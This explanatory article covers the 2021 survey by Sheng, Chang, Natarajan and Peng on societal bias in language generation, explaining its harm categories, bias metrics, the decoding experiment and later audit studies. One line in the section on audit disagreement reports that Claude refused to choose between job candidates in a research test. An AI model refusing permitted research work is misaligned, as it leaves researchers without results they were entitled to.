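# "Societal Biases in Language Generation: Progress and Challenges", the 2021 survey by Sheng, Chang, Natarajan and Peng

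## What is the survey, and how has it been used since?

*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) is a survey of research on how computer systems that write text treat demographic groups differently. Emily Sheng, Kai-Wei Chang, Prem Natarajan and Nanyun (Violet) Peng posted it online on 10 May 2021 and last revised it on 22 June. That August they presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. Most of the nineteen-page paper reviews other studies of where these differences come from, how to measure them and what might reduce them. It also describes four open problems. Sheng and colleagues ran an experiment as well, to test whether the procedure for choosing words changes the measured bias.

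Researchers at the University of Southern California's (USC) Information Sciences Institute and the computer science department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wrote the survey. Sheng earned a doctorate at USC with Natarajan and Peng as advisers, according to Underline's *Emily Sheng*, a biography on a site that hosts conference talks. Peng's name comes last on the paper, which fits that role because the last name in this field is usually that of a senior researcher who supervised the work. Peng spent three years at USC before moving to UCLA, and now directs a laboratory there that works mainly on creative and controllable text generation, with bias as one of several topics.

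The four had written together before. Sheng's *Publications* page lists joint papers from 2019, 2020 and 2021, starting with "The Woman Worked as a Babysitter", which introduced regard, a measure of how positively or negatively a text makes a group appear. They had contributed a fair share of the work in the young field they were reviewing, and their own papers recur in the survey.

### Why text generation got its own survey

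A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Given the prompt "The woman worked as", the model rates every candidate for the next token, and a separate procedure picks one and adds it to the text. Repeating these steps produces sentences and whole articles. The model learns its probabilities from very large collections of human writing. If the women in that writing are babysitters more often than engineers, the women in the model's sentences probably will be too.

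Sheng and colleagues gave two reasons for treating language generation separately. One is that these systems interact with users directly. Their example is an educational chatbot that responds more negatively to topics about a particular ethnicity. Students of that ethnicity have a reason to stop using it, and those who stop lose the benefits other students get.

The other reason is decoding, the procedure that turns a model's word probabilities into text. Systems that only sort texts into categories do not write text word by word, so earlier research on bias in those systems offered little insight into this step. Few researchers had studied how decoding affects bias in generated text, so Sheng and colleagues ran their own experiment.

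Generated text is also open-ended, and that makes the usual tests of fairness hard to apply. Those tests grew up around systems that deliver a verdict. Chu, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Fairness in Large Language Models*, use the example of credit approval: a lender's model approves or refuses each applicant, so anyone can compare the approval rates of men and women. A later and much longer survey, by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, puts the general condition into a formula:

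|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

Here G and G′ are any two social groups, M is a measured outcome for a group, and ε is the largest gap the tester will tolerate. For the lender, M is the approval rate. A generated paragraph about a woman's job has no approval rate, and the model may write a different paragraph on the next run, so the result depends heavily on what the tester chooses as M. Sheng and colleagues reported that most researchers defined bias loosely, as inequality between demographic groups, and measured it through proxies such as the tone of the text.

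Sheng and colleagues called their paper the first comprehensive survey of societal biases in language generation. The claim seems fair, but it depends on both "comprehensive" and "generation", because surveys of bias in language processing already existed. In 2019 Sun and colleagues had reviewed ways of reducing gender bias, and in 2020 Shah and colleagues had sorted the sources of bias, but both surveys dealt mainly with systems that interpret text, for instance by classifying it. Savoldi and colleagues had just covered machine translation, which is a generation task, but they looked only at that task and only at gender bias.

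Blodgett and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" in language processing and found that researchers used the word inconsistently, often without saying who is harmed or why that is wrong. Sheng and colleagues said they wrote with that paper's recommendations in mind, and they responded by discussing harms, but they kept the loose definition of bias for the measurements.

### Two families of tasks, and mostly one kind of bias

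The survey sorts generation tasks into two families. In a continuation task, the system produces text that follows a prompt. Autocomplete is the simplest example, and dialogue also counts, with the user's message as the prompt. In a transformation task, the system turns an existing text into another one. The main example is translation, and the other is re-writing, such as changing the grammatical gender of a sentence or replacing a slanted phrase with a neutral one. Re-writing fits the scheme a little awkwardly, because many re-writing systems are tools that researchers built to remove bias, while the studies of autocomplete and translation mostly look for bias in systems built for other purposes.

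The survey's division of tasks into two families made sense in 2021, when a translation system and a chatbot were usually separate programs. Gallegos and colleagues have since described models that can do many tasks from an instruction in ordinary language, with few or no worked examples. When such a model translates a text, the translation is itself a continuation of the prompt. The two families still describe different kinds of request, and a bias found in one may not appear in the other, but the same model can now handle both.

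Sheng and colleagues arranged the existing bias studies in a table by task and demographic dimension: gender, profession, race, religion, sexuality and a catch-all category. Gender has by far the most entries. Autocomplete studies cover the most dimensions, including race and religion, while almost all translation studies are about gender.

The translation result has a technical explanation. Some languages mark gender where others don't, so a system translating into a language that does has to supply the missing gender. For example, Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so a system translating "o bir doktor" into English has to pick one. If it picks "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses, researchers can count the stereotyped choices. No comparable feature of grammar exposes a system's associations about religion or race. Part of the imbalance therefore reflects what was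 easy to measure, which is a poor guide to where the harm is.

Sheng and her colleagues found hardly any studies of bias in generating stories, poetry, paraphrases, or summaries written in the system's own words. For stories, they knew of only one, a 2021 analysis of gender by Lucy and Bamman. Sheng had worked on a poetry system with Uthus in 2020, but the problem there was in how the system retrieved lines of verse, so it did not count as generation.

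The field still appears to be centred on gender. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed ten years of research from four organisations and conferences, including ACL. They searched titles and abstracts by keyword, screened 727 papers by hand and kept 189. Of those, 151 (79.9%) studied gender, followed by race or ethnicity with 57 (30.2%), age (20.6%), religion (19.1%) and nationality (13.2%). The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can study several groups. Ghosh and Wilson also found the work on gender narrow. Thirty-seven papers were about gender and occupation, and research of that kind often uses American employment figures as its baseline.

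These numbers roughly agree with the picture from 2021. But the review covers bias in AI generally, including systems that don't generate text, and it pools the whole decade, so a recent turn away from gender could be hidden in the total. I wouldn't expect a large one, but that is a guess, and it would take a count by year to settle it.

Blodgett and colleagues' complaint still applies too. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. More than half of those 155 appeared in the last five years of the period, after the complaint was published.

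### Three kinds of harm

An inequality in generated text matters because of its effects on people. Sheng and colleagues describe three kinds of harm, two drawn from earlier work and one they added.

Representational harm is unfair portrayal through stereotypes, misrepresentation or insult. Sheng and her colleagues' examples include translation systems that attach occupations to one gender, as in the Turkish case. They acknowledged that nobody had a good way to measure how such portrayals affect people and suggested long-term work with other disciplines.

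Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. Sheng et al. had few cases to draw on because fluent text generators were new, and the real one they cited is an arrest that resulted from a machine-translation error. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police detained him for some hours. The case is an awkward fit because the definition requires inequality, and one bad translation doesn't establish that the software failed Arabic speakers more often than others. They also make a stronger, more general argument: when a technology works badly for some people, it becomes a barrier to them, and they lose chances in work, education and health.

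The third kind, "vulnerability impacts", can lead to the other two. Generated text can leave a group more open to manipulation or injury. For example, a model might reveal personal data that someone then misuses, and the victims could lose opportunities as a result. It might also give a group misinformation, and when members act on it, outsiders may take their behaviour as confirming a stereotype. Sheng and colleagues thought naming this stage separately would help people recognise the harms that follow.

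Later classifications have mostly left out the survey's third category, vulnerability. Gallegos and colleagues define social bias through representational and allocational harms alone. They also count worse performance for one group as a representational harm, whereas Sheng and colleagues discussed it under allocation, because the group can lose opportunities as a result. Ghosh and Wilson use the same two categories and divide representational harm into stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and unequal quality of service. They credit that list to Dev and colleagues, whose *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2022) is organised under the same five headings. Sheng, Chang and Peng co-wrote that paper, so they moved to a finer scheme fairly quickly, and others adopted that scheme instead of the survey's.

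Peng has described the danger in more general terms. In UCLA Samueli's *Q&A with Professor Violet Peng*, an undated interview from Peng's time as an assistant professor, Peng said that AI can learn and even amplify implicit societal biases from its training data, and so "generate disturbing outputs and create crises in trust". The concern about trust is similar to the survey's example of a chatbot that drives students away. Peng also called the group's work on analysing, quantifying and reducing these biases "pioneering". The 2019 paper partly supports that description, but the interview is partly about what donors' money had made possible, which may have encouraged a favourable account of the work.

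### What later researchers took from it

Citation counts give only a rough upper limit on the survey's influence. Rankless' *Emily Sheng*, a 2026 profile based on the open scholarly index OpenAlex, credits Sheng with 409 citations across ten papers, counting only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. The survey accounts for at most part of that total, and the profile gives no separate figure for it. By comparison, Ghosh and Wilson put the paper by Blodgett and colleagues at over 1,400 citations in less than five years. The two numbers come from different counts and aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to say that the paper by Blodgett and colleagues did more to shape the debate about what "bias" means.

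Gallegos and colleagues write in their introduction that language models inherit stereotypes and demeaning language, which harm marginalised communities most. One of the three references they give for this is "Sheng et al. 2021b", which is very probably the survey, though Sheng co-authored three papers that year. If so, they cite it as evidence that the problem exists. When explaining how their work differs from earlier surveys, they name five others, but not the one by Sheng and colleagues.

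The two surveys are similar in places, but they organise the material differently, so the similarity is weak evidence that one was based on the other. Sheng and colleagues look for where bias enters a system at each stage, from training data to the choice of words to deployment. Gallegos and colleagues start from what a researcher has access to. They sort measurements by whether they require the model's internal representations of words, its word probabilities or only the finished text. They sort test datasets by structure, into pairs of sentences that differ in the social group mentioned and prompts for the model to continue. They sort remedies by stage, according to whether they change the input, the training, the model's behaviour as it generates text or the output afterwards.

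That last scheme is the closest to the 2021 survey's, which also grouped remedies by when they act. But researchers on fairness in machine learning had long divided remedies into those applied before, during and after training, and either team could have adapted the idea from them. Chu and colleagues use nearly the same categories as Gallegos and colleagues for both measurements and remedies. These similarities are not evidence that either group based its categories on the 2021 survey.

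This line of research is easier to trace through the authors' own work. Chang (2021) gave an invited talk at a machine-learning workshop under almost the same title, *Societal Bias in Language Generation*. Peng (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness*, connected the subject to the laboratory's main interest, arguing that generation models struggle to be coherent and creative on open-ended tasks and also "exhibit and even amplify social biases". In 2023 Peng and Chang co-wrote a study of reference letters written by ChatGPT. Chu and colleagues open their survey with its finding that the letters described "Kelly" as warm and likeable and "Joseph" as a natural leader. Because employers may use reference letters to decide whom to hire, the study is much closer to allocational harm, which had few examples in 2021, than earlier tests using one-line prompts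 about what a woman worked as.

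## How can bias in generated text be measured?

Comparing approval rates, as in the credit example, is a fairness test called demographic parity. Stricter tests also require knowing whether each decision was right. Equal opportunity requires a system to approve the same share of deserving people in every group, and equalized odds also requires it to approve the same share of undeserving people in every group. These definitions work fairly well for programs that interpret text. A hate speech detector, for example, is right or wrong about each post, so a researcher can check whether it makes more mistakes with posts about one group than another.

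Some generation tasks come close to having a right answer. If an English text makes clear that a nurse is a woman, a Spanish translation should use "enfermera", and researchers can count the errors. No continuation of "The woman worked as" can be marked right or wrong in this way, so for open-ended text researchers have only proxies for bias, such as tone or the words that appear near "she".

### Whose treatment the measure is about

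*Societal Biases in Language Generation* uses an existing distinction between three directions of bias: towards the people a text describes, the people who write it and the people it addresses. Most studies up to 2021 examined bias towards the people described, which is the easiest direction to study because the group and the signs of bias both appear in the text.

Researchers can use dialect to study bias towards writers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, in some tests as pairs with the same meaning. They then measured the probability the models assigned to words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. Although the prompts never mentioned race, the models' associations with African American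 English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments on people since the 1930s.

Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These trials are too artificial to predict real court decisions, but they show that dialect alone can change a decision. When the researchers explicitly asked about African Americans, the models' descriptions were much more positive, so a test that names the group can miss this bias.

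African American English differs from standard English in prestige as well as in the race of most of its speakers, and either could explain the penalty. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English, which has prestige in Nigeria, and Nigerian Pidgin, which has little. They put 260 sentences in all four varieties to ten models and scored adjectives for a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate:

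q(adjective) = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English)

The score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from race. However, the Nigerian sentences came from a language model, and only two native speakers checked them.

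The third direction matters most for chatbots. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI generated new responses to real opening messages to ChatGPT under different user names. A second language model compared the responses without being given the name used for each one. One message asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the response for a woman's name suggests teaching projects and the response for a man's name suggests engineering ones, the pair counts as a harmful stereotype.

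A chatbot's answers vary anyway, so pairs like this also occur by chance. Suppose ChatGPT gives each kind of project half the time, whatever the name. A quarter of the pairs will then fit the stereotype and another quarter will reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

H = (rate of stereotyped pairs) − (rate of reversed pairs)

In the example, H is zero. For gender, the measured rate was below 0.1% over a random sample of English prompts. Rates were highest for story writing, where the old GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the answers.

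The test seems sensitive enough to detect higher rates than these, because the same models scored roughly 3 to 12 times higher before the last stage of their training. But the language model's judgements matched human raters' less closely on race than on gender. Swapping names also misses differences in how people write and what they ask about, which the dialect studies partly cover. OpenAI tested its own product on private data, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't check the results.

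### Regard and the 2019 study

The obvious proxy for bias toward the people a text describes was sentiment, the overall positivity or negativity of the language. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) argued that sentiment often doesn't match how the text portrays those people. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, where XYZ stands for a member of any group. Conversely, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is a sad sentence that makes XYZ look good. They proposed measuring regard instead, which depends only on how the text portrays the group.

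The researchers wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect ("XYZ was known for") and five about occupation ("XYZ worked as"). Replacing XYZ with a woman, a man, or a Black, White, gay or straight person gave 60 prompts. For each prompt, they picked six generated samples, three that VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool, scored as positive and three it scored as negative. They hid the group in each of these 360 samples, and three people labelled every sample for sentiment and regard. The study kept the 302 samples that most labellers called positive, neutral or negative, and dropped those that fell into other categories.

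On respect prompts, the sentiment and regard labels had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means an identical ordering of the samples. On occupation prompts it was only 0.70, probably because descriptions of respect are full of adjectives, while a job title can be neutral in tone and still carry a stigma. The 0.95 may slightly overstate how closely sentiment matches regard, because the samples came from the positive and negative parts of VADER's scale. Both sets of labels also came from people. VADER's own scores correlated less strongly with the regard labels, at 0.69 for respect and 0.54 for occupation, and these figures are more relevant to a researcher who wants to score text with software.

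To score regard automatically, Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 212 of the samples, used 60 for development and tested it on the remaining 30. It was right about 78–79% of the time, over 20 points better than the alternatives. But with only 30 test examples, the margin of error is around 15 percentage points either way. This is weak evidence for the accuracy of a tool that other researchers went on to use, and that Sheng and colleagues used in the survey's own experiment.

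The study's results for gender depended on the prompt. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote more negatively about men than about women after respect prompts, but the reverse was true after occupation prompts. After both kinds, it wrote more negatively about Black people than White people and about gay people than straight people. A researcher who used only one kind of prompt would have reported a clear gender bias without knowing that the other kind produced the opposite result.

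### Turning texts into scores

The survey describes four main proxies for bias. One of them, the regard ratio, is a set of three percentages for each group. A ratio of 30-50-20 means that 30% of the texts showed negative regard, 50% neutral and 20% positive.

The sentiment ratio has the same form but compares continuations of prompts in two dialects. Groenwold and colleagues introduced it in 2020 using 2,019 pairs of tweets. Hofmann and colleagues took their matched pairs from the same source. In the survey's version, VADER scores each text from −1 to 1, and scores of −0.05 or below count as negative and 0.05 or above as positive.

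A sentiment tool's scores may depend on a text's dialect as well as its tone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports an audit in which the sentiment labels for two versions of the same text differed in 15% to 53% of pairs. The survey uses VADER partly because it applies fixed rules and doesn't learn associations from data, which may make it less prone to this problem. But if the tool does favour one dialect, part of the measured gap comes from the tool.

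Huang and colleagues' individual and group fairness scores, also from 2020, compare whole distributions of sentiment scores. They use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average change needed to make one set of scores match the other. If two texts about people from one country score −0.5 and 0.5, and two about people from another both score 0, the averages are identical but the distance is 0.5.

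For individual fairness, researchers change only the group in a template such as "People from [country] are", and average the distances between the resulting sentiment distributions. For group fairness, they average the distance between each group's distribution and the distribution for everyone:

group fairness score = average over groups g of W₁(P_g, P_all)

W₁ is the distance, P_g is the distribution of sentiment scores for group g, and P_all is the distribution for all groups together. A score of zero means no measured difference in either case, so higher scores mean less fairness, despite the metrics' names.

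The fourth proxy, adapted from Bordia and Bowman's work of 2019, ignores tone and looks at which words appear near gendered ones. For every other word w, researchers estimate its probability within 20 words of a female term (f) and of a male term (m). The score is

μ = average of |log(P(w|f) / P(w|m))|

Suppose a set of texts contains two such words. "Nurse" has a probability of 0.02 near female terms and 0.005 near male ones, a ratio of 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. "Engineer" has probabilities of 0.005 and 0.01, a ratio of 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is -0.69. The mean of the absolute values, 1.39 and 0.69, is 1.04. The mean would be the same if either or both words were equally skewed towards the other gender, because the absolute value removes the direction.

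Sheng and colleagues call a single accumulated score like this an absolute evaluation. A relative evaluation keeps a separate result for each group, as the regard ratio does. They thought absolute evaluations suited transformation tasks, where success is easier to define, and they found relative evaluations mostly in continuation tasks. The pattern isn't strict, since three of the survey's first five examples of absolute evaluation are continuation tasks.

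"Societal Biases in Language Generation: Progress and Challenges" argues that relative evaluation adapts more easily to concerns about harm. A gap in regard matters more when it disadvantages a group that people already look down on, and a single score for all groups could "erase historical inequalities". Counting gendered words also treats every difference as bias, including harmless ones. Absolute scores still give someone trying to reduce bias a convenient target. Researchers can calculate an absolute score from relative results, so publishing the results for each group seems safer.

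### Do the measures agree?

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, varied the details of such tests to see whether the conclusions held. They divided the average score for text about women by the average for text about men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. When GPT-2 added 10 tokens to each prompt, the toxicity ratio was 1.07. With 50 tokens it was 1.43, which looks like a substantial bias against women. With a second set of prompts, the ratio instead fell slightly, from 1.27 to 1.23.

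The choice of scoring tool mattered as well. VADER gave a sentiment ratio of 1.03, slightly favouring women, and a second tool gave 0.94, slightly favouring men. Both ratios are close to 1, and there is some doubt about the second tool because the paper describes it as trained for sentiment on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with no sentiment labels. This may be a mistake in the write-up. The disagreement is more worrying for the larger GPT-3, where two toxicity tools gave ratios of 1.83 and 0.85 on the same generated texts.

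Some of the texts were not derogatory to the people they were supposed to be about. One tool gave a toxicity score of 0.98 to a sentence in which a bride is raped. Toxicity scores have the same flaw that Sheng and colleagues found in sentiment scores. They measure the language of a text and not its attitude to the group.

Akyürek and colleagues recommended reporting results for several prompt sets, tools and settings side by side, and having people check a sample. The survey had also recommended using several metrics. If the metrics all measured the same bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order.

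Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten instruments for measuring bias to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They rebuilt the instruments to measure gender bias in occupations, with 268 test items in total, and put each item to each model three times. Eight instruments detected bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, use direct questions about stereotypes, and the models nearly always gave neutral answers such as "unknown" or "equal".

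The rankings from the eight instruments did not agree. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07. Random rankings would agree at least this much 83% of the time. This comparison covers only nine models because Claude refused to choose between job candidates.

The instruments may have disagreed because the models were too similar to rank. To test this, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models. Some instruments then gave more consistent results. The reliability of one that asks for descriptions of people rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But agreement between instruments remained low, with a W of 0.13 across all sixteen models. The researchers concluded that the instruments probably measure different things. That seems right, but some instruments had as few as 12 items, and the test could have missed weak agreement.

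The direction of the bias better supports their explanation. On a scale where positive scores fit male-favouring stereotypes, free descriptions of people averaged +0.57. When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, the average was −0.37, favouring women. For social class, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, though their free descriptions still leaned mildly towards the stereotype. The sentiment of open-ended text, one of the survey's main proxies, was close to zero for gender (−0.04).

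It is still worth using several metrics, but averaging them can hide bias. A model that stereotypes women in stories and favours them in hiring could score as neutral overall. The survey's objection to combining groups in absolute scores applies equally to combining tests.

### Asking about one person or two

The wording of a question can also create or remove a measured bias. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models about people either separately ("Should the school hire Mary?") or together ("Who should be hired? A: Mary, B: James"). This differs from the survey's relative evaluation, in which the researcher compares the groups afterwards and the model may see only one at a time. They adapted existing tests to both formats and calculated a parity gap:

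PG = average of [P(model favours target 1) − P(model favours target 2)]

The targets are two groups or, in some tests, a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped statement. The gap runs from −1 to 1, and zero means equal treatment. The main results for gender cover ten models and five tests, and the gap was wider in the side-by-side format in 48 of the 50 combinations. For instance, one version of Llama 3.1 had a gap of about zero when it evaluated men and women separately for some advantage, and 0.77 in favour of women when the prompt required a choice between them. This second gap fell to 0.24 without an instruction to reason step by step.

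These results help to explain the neutral answers on BBQ. When Marcuzzi and colleagues offered "Prefer not to answer" in side-by-side questions, models chose it in 80% to nearly 100% of cases. When they removed the option, all ten models leaned towards the stereotype. Marcuzzi and colleagues call the option's effect on the remaining answers marginal, but on BBQ it shrank the gap by more than five percentage points in nine of the ten models. A high rate of neutral answers therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair, though it does limit how often the bias appears.

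Guey and colleagues contrast free text with forced choices, but the BBQ results suggest that a question's subject matters as well as its format. Models tended to favour women when they had to choose who should get an advantage, but when they had to guess who fits a stereotype, as in BBQ, they still followed the stereotype.

Dialect tests show a similar effect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate Groenwold and colleagues' tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The ratings were more biased against African American English when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, and labelling the dialects increased the bias. Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the group made answers less negative, but they named African Americans, not the dialect, so the two results may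 be compatible. When the dialects were not labelled, other versions of one of the three models did not consistently show the side-by-side effect.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats when the question contained enough information for a correct answer. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and only in English. But employers compare applicants, so a test that presents one person at a time may underestimate the bias in a system used for hiring.

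### Documenting what a measure measures

After the survey, Sheng, Chang and Peng worked with Dev and other colleagues on a proposal for documenting bias measures better. They labelled 43 existing measures by the harms each one captures and wrote a list of questions for anyone who creates a new one. The questions include how the measure defines bias, whether the evaluation is absolute or relative, how its results correlate with those of other measures, and whether a good score could ever show that a system has no bias.

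Dev and colleagues applied the questions to the 2019 regard study and found that it had no explicit definition of bias. This is a little harsh, because the study describes bias as systematically producing text with different inclinations towards different groups. But it doesn't specify which harm that causes, so they had to infer that regard captures stereotyping and disparagement.

Guey and colleagues later answered the question about correlation for ten instruments, with discouraging results. Documentation can make such disagreements easier to understand, since readers can see that one test has the model write a description and another has it make a hiring decision. Dev and colleagues warned that documentation doesn't make a measure valid and might give a poor one false credibility. They also observed that in open-ended generation, the harm under study depends more on the metric than on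 the dataset, because prompts give researchers little control over what a model writes. The choice of metric therefore needs the most justification, and reporting a difference on that metric isn't enough to justify it.

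## Where does the bias come from, and does the way words are chosen change it?

In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng and her colleagues look for sources of bias at five points: training data, model architecture, decoding, evaluation and deployment. The most familiar source is training data. Language models learn from web pages, which contain plenty of prejudice, and developers usually do little more than remove faulty text and anything containing a forbidden word. Filtering by forbidden words can also remove the conversations of marginalised groups. Collecting more data may not help, since one translation study in the survey found that it made the output more fluent but possibly more biased.

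The architecture of a translation system affects how much information about gender it retains. Systems with separate components for each language retain more than systems that share components between languages, and their translations are less biased.

Evaluation can favour one variety of language over another. Perplexity, a common score, measures how improbable a text is according to a reference model. If that model was trained on little African American English, good writing in the dialect will score badly, and developers who rely on the score will prefer systems that avoid the dialect.

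Sheng and colleagues, drawing on Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), argue that deploying a system can create a feedback loop. Anyone can suggest corrections to Google Translate, but most suggestions may concern languages it already handles well. People who get bad translations stop using it, so the company receives even less data from them and the gap in quality between languages widens. This is plausible, but the survey reports no measurements of the loop in a real text generator.

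### Are larger models more biased?

The survey's main evidence on model size comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) and is now dated. That paper describes a method for measuring how much of a model's gender bias passes through each of its internal components. In GPT-2, a few components carried most of the bias, and larger versions were more biased. Sheng and colleagues warned that extending such findings to other models would require more evidence.

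Newer results on model size depend on the test. In *EuroGEST* (2025), a study of gender stereotypes in European languages, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose with size in every model family. *StereoTales* (2026) reports no such trend in open-ended stories from 23 models. Small, medium and large models produced medians of 34, 30 and 33 harmful associations. Models that users ranked as more capable produced slightly more, but that result was only borderline significant.

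Marcuzzi and colleagues found both patterns in one study. They correlated the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) with the size of the bias, for five tests and three kinds of group. Nine of the 15 correlations were significant and positive when the models compared two groups side by side, but only one was when they evaluated each group separately, which is about what chance would produce.

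More capable models can be less biased. In *DIF*, Yin and Huang (2025) gave eight models 1,000 maths problems and told them to answer as, for example, an Asian or a female American assistant. The models that solved more problems tended to be less affected by the persona. Larger models are therefore not always more biased, though they seem to be on tests in which a model has to choose between groups or between stereotyped and other sentences.

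### Four ways to choose a word

Sheng et al. studied decoding more closely than any other source of bias. Suppose the prompt is "The woman worked as a" and there are only five possible next words. The table shows how often each word would appear under different decoding methods.

| Next word | Model's probability | Greedy search | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-k, k = 2, temperature 0.7 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
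| nurse | 40% | 100% | 62% | 66% | 47% |
| teacher | 25% | 0% | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| doctor | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| chef | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| pilot | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy search always takes the likeliest word. Beam search keeps the b likeliest partial texts at each step and finally picks the likeliest complete one. With b = 2, it would keep "nurse" (probability 0.40) and "teacher" (0.25). If the best word to follow "nurse" has a probability of 0.3 and the best to follow "teacher" has 0.6, the two-word texts have probabilities of 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Beam search would then choose the text starting with "teacher". Both methods always produce the same text from the same prompt.

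Top-k and nucleus sampling draw words at random. Top-k keeps the k most likely words and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose total probability exceeds p. Here "nurse" and "teacher" make up only 65%, so the set must also include "doctor". A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, and values below 1 favour the more likely words.

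### The survey's experiment

Sheng and colleagues applied all four methods to three models of similar size: GPT and XLNet, with 110 million parameters each, and GPT-2, with 117 million. They set b to 16 for beam search, k to 40 with a temperature of 0.7 for top-k, and p to 0.95 for nucleus sampling. They scored the texts on regard, sentiment, individual fairness, group fairness and gendered words. These are their results for GPT-2, with averages for regard:

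| Method | Regard, Black | Regard, White | Individual fairness | Group fairness | Gendered words | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | – | – | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.91 | 880 |
| Beam | – | – | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.90 | 845 |
| Top-k | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2,117 |
| Nucleus | −0.33 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2.00 | 3,443 |

Higher is better for regard, and lower is better for the other three scores. The vocabulary column shows how many different words appear in the texts for the fairness tests. The researchers left out regard scores for the search methods because ten prompts per group yield only ten texts. For the sampling methods, they generated 1,000 texts per group.

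When GPT-2 switched from top-k to nucleus sampling, the gap in regard between its texts about Black and White people shrank from 0.23 to 0.17, but its texts about both groups became more negative. With 1,000 texts per group, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 0.04, so it is weak evidence by itself. The gap between gay and straight people fell much further, from 0.54 to 0.31. Across three pairs of groups and three models, eight of the nine gaps narrowed and one stayed the same. A developer who looked only at the gaps would therefore prefer nucleus sampling, even though average regard fell in 17 of 18 cases.

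The decoding method made little difference to sentiment for the two dialects. On the other three measures, Sheng and colleagues found beam search the least biased, followed closely by greedy search and then by the two sampling methods.

Beam search also produced the dullest text. Given a prompt about what a Black person was known for, GPT added nothing, and GPT-2 produced a sentence that used "his blackness" twice. XLNet with beam search had the best individual fairness score in the experiment, 0.08, but it used just 217 different words in response to 730 prompts, and its texts averaged eight words, including the prompt. Text this short and repetitive leaves little room for differences in how people are described.

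### Would a fair model score zero?

Sheng and colleagues acknowledged that diversity could confound these scores, and that a correlation with diversity is unsurprising given how the metrics work. The problem is most serious for individual fairness, because they generated only one text per prompt. The individual fairness metric should compare two distributions of sentiment scores, but with one text on each side, it measures only the difference between two scores.

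A model might treat Syria and France identically, with half its texts about each country scoring 0.5 for sentiment and half scoring −0.5. If a researcher draws one text for each country, the scores match half the time and differ by 1 the other half, so the expected distance is 0.5 even though the true distance is zero. With 100 texts per country, the expected distance between the average scores would fall to about 0.06. Greedy search doesn't have this problem because it involves no random draws.

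The survey's sentiment results give a rough estimate of how much random variation affects the individual fairness scores. With nucleus sampling, 20% of the texts GPT-2 generated from African American English prompts were negative, 49% were neutral and 31% were positive. If those categories score −0.5, 0 and 0.5, two texts picked at random differ by 0.37 on average. The same calculation for top-k sampling gives 0.33. The individual fairness scores were 0.36 for nucleus sampling and 0.32 for top-k. The match is partly luck, because the fairness tests used other prompts and the 0.5 is a guess. But random variation alone could explain most of the bias that this metric found in the sampled texts.

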